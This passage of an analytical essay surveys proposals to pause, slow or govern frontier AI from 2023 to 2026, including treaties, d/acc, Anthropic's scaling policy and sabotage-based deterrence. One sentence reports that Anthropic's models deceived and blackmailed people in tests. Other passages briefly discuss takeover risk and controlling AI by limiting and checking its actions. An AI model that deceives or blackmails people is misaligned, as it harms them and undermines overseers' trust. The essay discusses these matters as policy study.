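Critics have accused Yudkowsky, who belongs to neither group, of calling for violence because of the airstrikes in his article. *Eliezer had a response on twitter to the criticism* reproduces his answer. He says that every law ultimately rests on force, since people who defy it go to prison, and that an honest writer should admit the harm a policy may do. He distinguishes lawful force, which a state uses to uphold a law or treaty, from unlawful force by individuals, which he rejects. He also denies that he proposed using nuclear weapons. He says he meant that governments should be ready to destroy a dangerous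 data centre by conventional means even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation. He thinks they should announce this in advance, because both world wars began when countries misjudged what others would fight over.

By this distinction, he is not inciting individuals. The distinction fits his own proposal less well, because a treaty normally binds only the countries that sign it, and he wants its members to strike a country that has not signed. He concedes that this would be extraordinary and cites Israel's bombing of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor in 1981. The United Nations Security Council unanimously condemned that attack as a violation of the UN Charter. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Several readers on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that bombing a data centre in China would be different, and one who put p(doom) below 20% called the plan "absolutely insane".

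That reader had a point about the numbers. Risking a nuclear war makes sense only to someone who thinks the data centre is more dangerous than the war, and Yudkowsky was writing for governments that had come to believe this. He made the proposal in case many people one day decided that they didn't want to die, but he did not expect governments to be convinced, and wrote that he had spent twenty years trying to create other options.

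PauseAI avoids the question of force by asking every country to sign. Yudkowsky thinks a plan that needs universal consent is impossible, and he is probably right, given how few treaties every state has joined. But a coalition would have milder options than bombing a country that stayed outside. Its members could refuse to sell that country advanced chips, because chip-making is concentrated in few places, which also makes inspection feasible.

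### The debate of September 2023

In September 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum held a debate on whether to pause AI. Most of the participants took the danger seriously, so they argued about whether a pause would reduce it. Nora Belrose, a machine-learning researcher, argued that a pause would probably backfire. David Manheim defended a moratorium under an international treaty, and Elmore urged people to make the case to the public. Grace had addressed early versions of the main objections the year before.

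Opponents feared a burst of progress when the pause ended. If the largest training run normally grows fourfold each year, and governments forbid larger runs for two years but let companies keep making and buying chips, the first run after the pause could be 16 times the size of the last one before it. Developers would skip the sizes in between, where they might have found problems while the systems were still weak. This is a serious objection for people who agree with Christiano that developers can learn as ability rises.

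The burst would not make dangerous AI arrive sooner than it would have without a pause, since developers would have reached the same training size by then anyway. Governments could also reduce the burst by raising the limit gradually. If the limit doubled every six months after the pause, the sixteenfold increase would take another two years. Companies would buy fewer chips if they could not use them for larger runs, and a treaty could restrict the chips too. Training methods would keep improving in the meantime. If they became three times as efficient each year, governments would have to lower a limit of 10^25 FLOP to about 10^24 after two years to keep models from becoming more capable, which is why Yudkowsky wanted the ceiling to fall over time.

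Belrose and others also argued that a pause would help careless developers, because only the careful ones would obey it. A six-month pause would halve a careful laboratory's lead if that lead were a year, and would put the laboratory behind if it were three months. This is a strong argument against a voluntary pause by a few companies. Defenders of a pause answered that it should bind everyone, as the signatories of the open letter had asked and as Manheim wanted a treaty to do. PauseAI is less consistent. It urges individual countries to act at once, while admitting that none will accept a disadvantage for long. The best justification for acting country by country is that nearly all the leading companies in 2024 were American, so one country's law would have covered most of them.

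Grace gave a different reply, which works even if some developers cheat. Like Yudkowsky when he gave up his own race argument, she saw no use in a careful team winning with an unsafe system. In 2023 no team knew how to make a superintelligence safe, so a pause would have given careless developers less of an advantage than it seemed.

Researchers would also have less to learn from during a pause, because they make progress on alignment partly by studying the latest systems. They might end up working on problems that more advanced systems don't have. The letter's signatories wanted researchers to spend the time making existing systems easier to understand, and there was plenty to do, because nobody could explain in any detail how GPT-4 produced its answers. Grace thought a year could also help because governments change and public opinion can turn quickly, as it did over the coronavirus in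 February 2020.

She granted that the timing matters if governments can delay AI only once. It might then be better to save the delay until systems are close to dangerous, when researchers would learn more from a month of study. This is the best argument for waiting, but waiting works only if somebody can recognise the right moment and has the power to stop everyone. Laws and inspectors also take years to arrange. A government could meet both concerns by putting them in place early and setting the first limit high.

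People also disagreed about whether a pause would ever end. Matthew Barnett, who later helped to found Mechanize, argued that governments would need very intrusive worldwide powers to enforce an indefinite pause. Grace had written that the fear of a permanent halt sounded so wild to her that she must be missing the reasoning. Her own list gives some reason for that fear, since it includes a ban on strep A vaccine trials that lasted about thirty years. Governments could address Barnett's concern by giving the treaty an expiry date and requiring its members to vote to renew it. But a few members could then end the pause by refusing, whether or not anyone had learned to build superintelligence safely.

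## 2023 to early 2026: positions between a halt and full speed

While PauseAI was holding its first protests, others were looking for ways to make AI less dangerous without stopping its development. They disagreed about how much time was left and who should be trusted to control AI.

### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin published *My techno-optimism* in November 2023, a 10,000-word essay that Fortune (2023) describes as a response to Andreessen's manifesto. Buterin agreed with Andreessen that technology is very beneficial and that delaying it does great harm, but he thought AI differed from other technologies and deserved unusual care. He also disliked the remedies both sides proposed. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, quotes his complaint about plans that give "a small group of people extreme and opaque power" in the hope that they will use it wisely.

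He called his alternative d/acc, where the "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. People should speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, and build them in ways that don't hand more power to a central authority. In *d/acc* (2025), a follow-up essay of January 2025, he lists four kinds of defence:

- physical defence, such as solar panels and batteries that keep a town running when the grid fails;
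- defence against disease, such as air filters, tests of wastewater, and vaccines that any modern medical facility could make from published instructions;
- defence of computers, for example by proving mathematically that a program does what it should;
- defence against deception, for example through Community Notes, the system on X that lets users attach corrections to misleading posts.

Buterin illustrates the idea with a pandemic in 2042. Air filters have already slowed the virus, and pocket testers can detect it in a single breath. About 60% of people wear a mask or stay at home when a tester prompts them to, so nobody has to order a lockdown. Partial cooperation like this could be enough. To use invented numbers, suppose each patient would infect three others and filters cut this to 1.8. If 60% of patients then infect nobody, the average falls to 0.72 and the outbreak dies out.

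He wants decentralisation partly because he thinks freedom depends on defence being easy. Where attacking is easy, people fight until the strongest take control, or they accept a protector who never gives the power back. He also thinks central authorities often cause the danger themselves. He cites Covid, which may have come from government-funded research and which the World Health Organization was slow to recognise as airborne. A decentralised version of e/acc would avoid a dictator, he says, but it would leave everyone exposed to attack and offer no good way to stop AI systems from taking power from humans in general.

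Buterin treats continued progress as nearly fixed. He accepts that some restraint has worked, including limits on the spread of nuclear weapons, but says it can't work forever, because whoever cheats most gets ahead. He thinks people can still choose which technologies arrive first. His position is weaker than the determinism of Barnett and colleagues at Mechanize, and their history of simultaneous inventions doesn't contradict it. Governments and donors can still fund vaccines before other technologies, even though two inventors may find the same process in the same year.

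### The emergency brake

The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from people worried about AI safety. They said his programme would be fine if the world had fifty years, but superintelligence might be only about six years away, so people also had to slow the dangerous technology down. In *d/acc* he accepts that this could be true and says what he would support if it is.

Buterin would begin with legal liability. Courts could make users, the companies that run AI services, and developers pay for the damage their systems do. He would also consider holding the owners of any equipment that an AI hacks and uses in a catastrophe liable, which would give anyone with a computer or a biology lab a reason to secure it. With liability, legislators don't have to guess which technology will be dangerous. But it can't deter a disaster that no courts survive, and it barely constrains armies, which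 he considers the most likely source of a catastrophe.

If liability were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years. Manufacturers would build a small trusted chip into industrial AI hardware, though not into laptops. The hardware would run only if it received weekly digital signatures from three international bodies, at least one with no military ties. The signatures would work for every machine or for none, so a government could not quietly exempt its army.

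A 90% cut in computing power would stretch a month's computing over ten months, and a 99% cut would stretch it over more than eight years. Better methods would gradually make up for the missing hardware. If their efficiency tripled each year, they would offset a 90% cut in about two years and a 99% cut in about four. Buterin says that a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later, so he treats the cut as a temporary measure while people build defences.

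The brake is hard to reconcile with the rest of d/acc. Because the hardware needs all three signatures, any one of the three bodies could stop most of the world's AI by refusing to sign, which is the single point of failure e/acc supporters warn about. Buterin can answer that the signatories could stop machines but not command them, and that they would have to stop their friends' machines too. He prefers this to Aschenbrenner's plan for America to win a decisive lead and then force limits on China.

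Advocates of a halt would ask who could impose the system. Coinlive, another cryptocurrency site, reports that a critic called the cut naive without military enforcement. Buterin reportedly agreed that it was a daunting task but said almost every proposal for dealing with strong AI was difficult. This answer is fair, but it gives up some of d/acc's appeal, because anyone can install an air filter without a treaty, whereas the brake requires the same cooperation between rival powers as PauseAI's proposal. One practical advantage over an immediate pause is that governments could install the brake before they agreed on whether to use it, and until then it would place little burden on developers.

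### Anthropic's if-then policy

Buterin would slow AI development when warning signs appeared. Anthropic had already tried to specify such signs in advance in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. In it, Anthropic promised that if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, the company would have certain safeguards in place before going further.

Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level. Level 3 was for models that might help people with modest skills make chemical or biological weapons. It required filters that block dangerous questions and answers, and better protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained neural network. The company switched on these safeguards in May 2025. It left the higher levels largely undefined, intending to define them as it learned more.

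The promise that mattered most to people who wanted a pause was Anthropic's commitment to pause training or delay release whenever its ability to build models outran its ability to meet the safety rules. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical essay by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the original text. As late as May 2025, Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

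Evan Hubinger, who had moved from MIRI to Anthropic, argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) that responsible scaling policies (RSPs) gave the pause movement the concrete proposal it lacked. A conditional pause also had a political advantage, since people who thought AI was safe could support it in the belief that its condition would never be met.

The policy always allowed exceptions, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research group, traces how they widened. The first version let Anthropic loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second let it do so if a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation.

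### Why the thresholds did not work as planned

Anthropic (2026) says that the policy pushed it to build stronger safeguards and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that blocking dangerous questions required work from teams across the company, many of which had other priorities. He believes they would not have achieved as much without a public goal.

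The thresholds themselves were less useful, because nobody could tell when a model had crossed one. By 2025 Anthropic's models were passing most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing them doesn't show that a model would help an amateur make a weapon. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

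Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, it could not show either that its models were safe or that they were dangerous, a situation Karnofsky calls a "grey zone" and expects to last a long time. This is a problem for every plan that depends on clear warning signs, including Buterin's brake and the suggestion that governments should delay a pause until systems are close to dangerous.

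The higher levels raised another difficulty because people understood them to require protection against hackers working for a state. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND that calls the strongest level of such security "currently not possible" and says it would probably need help from national security agencies. According to Karnofsky, the company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant abilities within two years. He saw no way to have the security ready by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or limiting use of the models so severely that the effect would be similar.

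Karnofsky also noticed that Anthropic's staff were under enormous pressure to find that a model had not crossed the line, because the company's own rules would stop it from developing further models if one had. He says he felt this pressure, but he doesn't think they made unreasonable decisions. A safety rule works badly if the people who decide whether a model has crossed the line would lose their business by saying that it had. One remedy is to make the consequences milder, as Anthropic did. Another is to have someone else decide. Anthropic says this would be the best arrangement for the industry, but it can't impose it on its competitors.

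### Version 3.0 and the pledge to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic moved protection against state hackers to its recommendations for the industry. Karnofsky calls the removal of implied commitments to pause unilaterally "the biggest change".

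An appendix describes when Anthropic would still hold back. Two of its promises apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams in fields such as weapons or AI.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Does it promise to delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | To make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, for as long as it believes the lead is significant |
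| Every close competitor can show strong safety measures | To match or exceed their level of safety | Yes, until it has caught up |
| One competitor has a better safeguard that costs no more | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
| A less careful competitor is close behind | To publish the risks and its reasons for going ahead | No |

The race argument applies to the situation in the last row, which is also the one Anthropic expects to be in. The company says that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful developers would lose the ability to do safety research.

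In place of the pledge, Anthropic promises to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also promises to publish a "roadmap" of safety goals, which it calls public targets, not hard commitments. Outside experts must review the reports in some circumstances. The changelog in a later edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further revisions by July.

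Williams and Freund say that Anthropic's old policy started from a high standard that the company could lower if competitors were careless, while the new one starts from a lower standard that it will raise if competitors are careful or far behind. They disliked the change at first, and they still think it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. But they came to prefer an honest statement to a promise the company wouldn't have kept. They also say that if the problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation than it is.

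### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Karnofsky says that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always said so. He concedes that people easily got the impression that the company was binding itself so that it could not back out later, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company in this way. Mowshowitz identifies him as Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, and quotes a 2023 exchange in which Hubinger scolded a critic for doubting that the conditions for a pause were clear.

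Hubinger replies that the conditions were clear and that Anthropic has since changed them. This is true, but a promise that someone can change whenever it becomes inconvenient is only a stated intention. Habryka himself thinks that Anthropic was right to abandon the old policy, which he considers unworkable, but that it should still answer for breaking its word. Yudkowsky said he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in it.

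The critics also point out that some people had joined Anthropic, or stopped opposing it, because they believed it would pause. If other companies and governments now give less weight to pledges to pause, an agreement between them will need inspectors and penalties, which take longer to arrange than a promise.

Karnofsky's case for the change depends on his view of the competitors. He doubts that the situation is a prisoner's dilemma, because some companies close behind the leaders would see a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. But in a prisoner's dilemma such as Grace's arms race, each player does gain most by carrying on while the other holds back. Karnofsky's observation is a good reason for Anthropic not to stop alone, but companies that would exploit a lone pause may still prefer a law that makes everyone pause.

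Karnofsky treats political will as something Anthropic must take as given. A commenter on LessWrong objected that Anthropic partly creates it. If the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that a pause was possible and desirable, politicians who now hear from the industry that it is neither might reconsider. Another commenter, answering a similar complaint, said that the new policy itself promotes outside audits and legislation. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, so he stands to gain if the company keeps going. This is a stronger reason to doubt his pessimism about politics than his argument about acting alone. Outsiders can check that argument against the behaviour of other companies, whereas whether his pessimism is justified depends on what companies like his ask for.

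### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rivals would stop a government determined to build superintelligence first, a problem that neither d/acc nor Anthropic's policy addresses. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on extinction. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang headed Scale AI, which supplies training data, when the paper came out.

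Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of attack by rivals would deter any state from seeking a monopoly on superintelligence. A state that builds superintelligence and keeps control of it may be able to disarm or dominate every other state. If it loses control, everyone is in danger. Its rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project whichever outcome they expect. They also have the means, because training the best models takes enormous data centres that are hard to hide or bury. A rival could start by spying, then secretly sabotage training runs, then attack the computers openly and finally bomb the buildings. Hendrycks and colleagues call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy, and say that the great powers are already in this position.

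They want governments to make the arrangement safer by telling each other which actions would provoke which responses, putting data centres far from cities, and letting rivals see enough of what happens inside to prevent panic. They would combine deterrence with tight control of AI chips, to keep the chips from terrorists, and with efforts to strengthen America's economy and chip industry.

Yudkowsky had proposed airstrikes to enforce a treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues think states would attack rival AI projects in self-defence even without one. This is a reason not to race, because if each side can wreck the other's project, neither can count on winning, and hurrying only invites an attack sooner. Like Aschenbrenner, Hendrycks and colleagues take the rivalry between states as fixed, but unlike him, they conclude that America should not try to win outright.

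### Would the threat deter anyone?

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to several critics. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a state loses the same thing whether it gives up its project or has it sabotaged, so it may as well try. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose superintelligence is worth 100 units to a state and the attempt costs 5. If s is the chance that sabotage destroys the project, the attempt yields 100(1 − s) − 5 on average, so the threat of sabotage deters the state only if s is above 95%. If sabotage also causes 100 units of other losses, such as damage to other industries, the average becomes 95 − 200s, and any chance above 47.5% is enough to deter.

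Deterrence therefore needs either near-certain sabotage or heavy losses beyond the project itself. Hendrycks and Khoja say that rivals would escalate step by step. They also say the threat would be useful even against a state that ignored it, because that state would have to spend money protecting its data centres, which would reveal its intentions. These are real benefits, but slowing a determined state falls short of the stability that the original paper promises.

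The rivals also need to know when to strike. The clearest trigger Hendrycks and colleagues offer is an "intelligence recursion", when AI systems develop their successors with no people involved. David Abecassis, another critic, warns that this could lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections it would take months or years. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that one country could get far ahead, because China has been only months behind the United States. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a small lead into a large one.

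Even if they are right about the speed, Anthropic's experience suggests that the trigger will be hard to see. Anthropic had full access to its own models and still could not tell whether they had passed its thresholds. A foreign intelligence service would have to judge from outside whether people were still directing a laboratory's research, and companies are likely to hand that work over to AI gradually. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that vague limits can deter, as they do for cyberattacks on power grids, and that governments can clarify them by talking. Vagueness is more dangerous here because sabotage has to come before the harm, which gives a government a reason to strike on weak evidence rather than risk acting too late.

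*The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, a LessWrong post, raises the related objection that the scheme has no Nash equilibrium (a situation in which no player gains by changing course alone), and concludes that the uncertainty would encourage miscalculation. Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics who point to this danger are really objecting to the race to superintelligence, which would frighten states into attacking whatever the two of them advised. That reply is strong against anyone who prefers an open race, but weaker against people who want a treaty.

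Hendrycks and Khoja do not reject a treaty, but they think rivals won't accept a halt unless they can detect and punish cheating, and that the threat of sabotage could push them towards inspections. The original paper, by Hendrycks and colleagues, dismissed voluntary pauses by industry, and Anthropic's later change of policy makes that judgement look sound. A supporter of PauseAI could accept all of this and add that governments might skip the sabotage and negotiate the inspections now. An accelerationist would object that this strategy lets any frightened government decide how far another country's industry may go.

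### AI as a normal technology

All of these plans assume that superintelligence could arrive suddenly and change the balance of power. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rejected this assumption in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to change the world, but over decades.

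They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people and organisations to use those products well. Companies can improve their models quickly while the later steps stay slow. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building and the work to suit, which took about forty years. Hospitals, courts and power companies have further reasons to move slowly, because mistakes there hurt people and the law requires evidence that a new tool is safe.

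If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, society will have time to find and fix problems through the usual means of industry-specific safety rules, liability, and better security. They think people can keep control of AI without a breakthrough in alignment, much as they control other complicated systems, by limiting what each AI system may do and checking its work. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted developers, because a failure or abuse at one of them would affect everybody. Like Buterin, they favor resilience, but they see far less need for an emergency brake.

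Narayanan and Kapoor have since narrowed the disagreement. In late 2025 they published a joint statement with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly escapes human control. Both groups accepted that AI would probably soon reach the top scores on most existing tests, that alignment was unsolved, and that a truly general AI deployed in the next few years would not be a normal technology. They still disagreed about how likely such an AI was in that time. In February 2026 Narayanan, Kapoor and colleagues reported that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with many steps, had become much more capable but only slightly more reliable. In their tests, recent agents still gave different results on repeated attempts and failed in ways that were hard to predict.

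An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and can't correct its errors will complete a hundred steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. That is a good reason for a hospital to wait, but AI companies can use unreliable agents in their own research, where a failed experiment does little harm and a test quickly shows whether a program works. Criminals can also tolerate many failures for the sake of one success. Anthropic's policy treats the use of AI in AI research as the urgent case and sets a threshold at the point where AI compresses two years of progress into one. Slow adoption by the rest of the economy would not prevent that acceleration, but the need for scarce chips or physical laboratories to run experiments might.

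An accelerationist could ask why a normal technology needs special attention from government. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that government rules helped make electricity and cars safe, often after many people had died. That precedent is reassuring only if AI failures kill few enough people for society to learn from them, so Narayanan and Kapoor's view depends, as Christiano's does, on dangerous failures arriving gradually.

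### "The Adolescence of Technology"

Amodei expects much less time. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he writes that AI more capable than Nobel prizewinners in most fields could be one or two years away, though it might take longer. He pictures it as a country of geniuses in a data centre and asks what a national security adviser would worry about if such a country suddenly appeared. His answers include AI systems that turn against people, terrorists with biological weapons, dictators with perfect surveillance, and widespread job losses.

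He nevertheless rejects what he calls doomerism, by which he means both the belief that disaster is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of talking about the risk. He blames that way of talking for the backlash against safety after 2023. He thinks MIRI mistakes a chain of plausible-sounding abstractions for proof that a powerful AI will almost certainly seek power. He says models have turned out to be stranger and more varied than single-minded pursuers of one goal, and that developers can study them and shape their characters. He accepts that some models could still become dangerous, and reports that Anthropic's models have deceived and blackmailed people in tests.

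This is a fair criticism of near-certainty, and it resembles Christiano's. It doesn't apply to most people who want a pause, because their case requires only a substantial risk, which Amodei concedes. MIRI also isn't fatalistic in his sense, since it calls for a halt.

Amodei considers stopping AI development untenable. He argues that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that its invention was probably inevitable once people had transistors. If one company stopped, he says, others would soon take its place, and if all the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would continue. He sees no way to persuade those countries to stop or to verify that they had.

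The claim about companies is well supported. Several have built models of similar ability within months of each other, and no laboratory paused after the 2023 letter. The claim about transistors has less support. It resembles Barnett and colleagues' determinism and, like it, does little to show whether powerful AI has to arrive this decade.

The claim about authoritarian countries is the race argument, and Amodei's policy weakens it. He wants democracies to deny China advanced chips and the machines that make them, and believes this could slow China's progress by several years. The democracies could then use some of the lead to build AI more carefully. But if chips are scarce and easy enough to control that export rules can hold back a great power, it would also be easier for inspectors to enforce an agreement with that power. And if the lead is, say, two years, the democracies could stop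 for one and still be ahead. Amodei allows for a modest slowdown of this kind, so "untenable" applies to a long or worldwide stop.

Amodei bases this on a judgement about what China's government would accept, and he might be right. China has strong military and economic reasons to continue, and no country has yet agreed to let foreigners inspect its largest data centres for this purpose. But nobody had seriously tested China's willingness when he wrote. His forecast that a negotiation would fail is weaker evidence than an actual failure would be, especially since his company would have to stop if the negotiation succeeded. Eight months later he was publicly calling for the industry to slow down, which suggests he had come to see at least the pace as open to choice.

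### "The AI Doc" and the apocaloptimist

Many of these people appear in *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a documentary that reached American cinemas in March 2026. Daniel Roher, who directed it with Charlie Tyrell, was about to become a father and wanted to know what kind of world his child would live in. He interviews people who expect extinction, then people who expect AI to cure diseases and end poverty, and then the heads of companies building AI, including Amodei and Altman.

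An "apocaloptimist" takes both the possible catastrophe and the benefits of AI seriously and believes that the outcome depends on what people do. This is a sound answer to fatalism. Chrysippus gave the same answer to the idle argument, the claim that acting is pointless because outcomes are fated.

The word "apocaloptimist" is much less useful for choosing between policies. Buterin, Hendrycks and a PauseAI volunteer who hopes for safe superintelligence one day could all adopt it. Amodei could too, while continuing to build the technology the volunteer wants him to stop work on. A viewer who adopts it after seeing the film still has to decide whether China would keep an agreement, and whether anyone will recognise a dangerous model before it does harm.

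## 2024 to November 2026: acceleration in government and election spending

Few people still called themselves effective accelerationists by the time *The AI Doc* reached cinemas, but the American government had adopted much of what the movement had wanted.

Guillaume Verdon, who started e/acc as Beff Jezos, probably has the most screen time of the optimists in the film. After watching it, Katja Grace, who had argued in 2022 for slowing AI down, asked on her blog, worldspiritsockpuppet, how much of a movement he speaks for. She suspects that it "barely exists". She can think of few well-known members apart from Verdon, and the three or so she has talked to held unorthodox views. Its supporters seem sometimes to hope that AI will replace humanity and sometimes to expect it to be too slow or ordinary to do harm. Grace thinks the movement looks larger than it is because it infuriates its opponents,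 trolls enjoy playing the villain, and journalists want somebody colourful to quote against AI safety. She guesses that the real opposition is more like an OpenAI employee who has heard of the danger, finds the subject annoying and hasn't thought much about it.

Others had already declared the movement over. On one account, the e/acc label set people apart in 2023 and 2024, when few people yet thought that AI mattered more than anything else, and it lost that purpose once everyone in technology agreed. On another, e/acc faded because it had won. Its supporters mostly wanted the government to leave the industry alone, and from January 2025 they had a president who promised to do that.

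Grace is judging from the people she knows, and someone who works on AI risk would not meet many accelerationists. But even if she is right that the group is small, it can have influence if a few powerful people read what its members write.

### Which links are documented

Marc Andreessen is the best-documented link between e/acc and Washington. In 2023 he joined the movement's live discussions on Twitter and said he believed in it too, according to DT Next's *The Automation Race*. After the 2024 election he recruited and interviewed candidates for jobs across the new administration, according to three unnamed people cited in The Washington Post's *Elon Musk isn’t the only tech leader*. Sriram Krishnan, a partner at Andreessen's firm until November 2024, advised the White House on AI policy until June 2026. The Revolving Door Project, which tracks officials' ties to business, notes that Krishnan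 credits his recruitment to David Sacks, the investor Trump had put in charge of AI and cryptocurrency policy, rather than to Andreessen.

So a man who professed e/acc helped choose the people who ran the government, but that doesn't show that e/acc changed what he did. As an AI investor, he would have had reason to oppose regulation even without Verdon's writing.

Verdon himself has a more direct link, since he sat on the board of Alliance for the Future, a think tank that campaigned against SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. Transformer's *Alliance for the Future director Brian Chau has history of racist, sexist remarks* says that the campaign made several false claims, including that the bill could send developers to jail for the "thoughtcrime" of AI research. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but OpenAI, Google and Meta had also opposed it, and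 they have far more influence in California than a new think tank.

Other cases show only a resemblance to effective accelerationism. Fortune (2025) called Sacks the leader of Washington's "accelerationists", which fairly describes the policy he favoured but doesn't make him a follower of Verdon. The people who ran the industry's election campaign came from crypto politics and Republican consulting. Josh Vlasto, one of the two heads of the super PAC network Leading the Future, was a longtime adviser to Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, as Molly White reports in her newsletter. The other, Zac Moffatt, runs the Republican consulting firm Targeted Victory. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* traces the network's methods to the crypto campaign, and the AI industry could have adopted them without effective accelerationism's ideas about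 thermodynamics.

### What the second Trump administration did

In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the largest AI models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Three weeks later, Vice President J. D. Vance told an international summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety", and he suspected large companies asking for safety rules wanted protection from competitors.

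The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, proposed removing regulations, building data centres and power stations faster, and selling American AI abroad. Fortune's reporter at the launch called the day a victory lap for the accelerationists. But the plan also recommended research into how AI models work internally and government tests for models that might help people make weapons. Verdon and bayeslord had said they supported alignment work, so they could have accepted these parts, but government tests are hard to reconcile with the view that the market should find every danger by itself.

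The plan, whose title begins *Winning the Race*, argues for speed on the grounds that America is in a race with China. At the launch, Vance said that America could not rest on its lead and that "if we regulate ourselves to death we should blame our own leaders" (Fortune, 2025). In Verdon and bayeslord's argument from physics, the universe favours whatever captures the most energy, so it doesn't matter whether the AI that does so is American or Chinese. Somebody who believed this would see limits on selling chips to China as one more form of central control, whereas somebody who feared a Chinese victory would want the limits tightened. An agreement under which China verifiably stopped would remove the reason to hurry for somebody who feared a Chinese victory, but not for somebody who believed the argument from physics.

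The Trump administration did not follow the race argument consistently. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200 chips, which were much better than the ones it could sell there before. Defenders of the decision said it would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. If the race is as close and decisive as the case against regulation requires, selling China better chips is a large risk to take to keep those companies as customers.

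### The attempts to override state laws

Congress had passed no general law on AI safety, so most of the binding rules in the United States came from the states. The trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The industry said companies could not follow fifty sets of rules and asked Congress to preempt state laws, meaning override them with federal law.

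That article and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) cover most of the attempts. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) describes the November 2025 attempt, and *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes the June 2026 draft.

| Date | Attempt | What happened |
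|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, inside a budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| November 2025 | Republicans in Congress circulate similar language | It did not become law |
| December 2025 | An executive order creates a team of government lawyers to sue states and denies some broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws | Colorado weakened its AI law before a court had ruled |
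| March 2026 | The White House asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Congress passed no such law |
| June 2026 | A House draft would override state laws for three years | 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against it |
| July 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission proposes to declare that federal rules override conflicting state laws | It asked for public comment |
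| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding duties for developers in three areas | In November a sponsor proposed to let stronger state laws stand |

Nearly every Republican senator voted against the accelerationists in the 99 to 1 vote, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they controlled Washington. None of the attempts had produced a statute by late November 2026, but they still had an effect, because an administration can discourage a state without changing the law. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican, wrote a bill that would have made the largest developers publish safety plans and report incidents. It passed a House committee without dissent, but then the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader calling it "unfixable", and it died there, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts. Fiefia beat a sitting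 state senator in the June primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, so the dispute evidently did him little harm with Republican voters.

The sponsor's change to the FRONTIER Act would let states require more of developers than federal law does, which the earlier version would have barred. A company that wanted one set of rules for the whole country would then in practice have to meet the strictest state's rules. CCIA had claimed that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that its economist expects from faster adoption of AI, based on the group's own assumptions.

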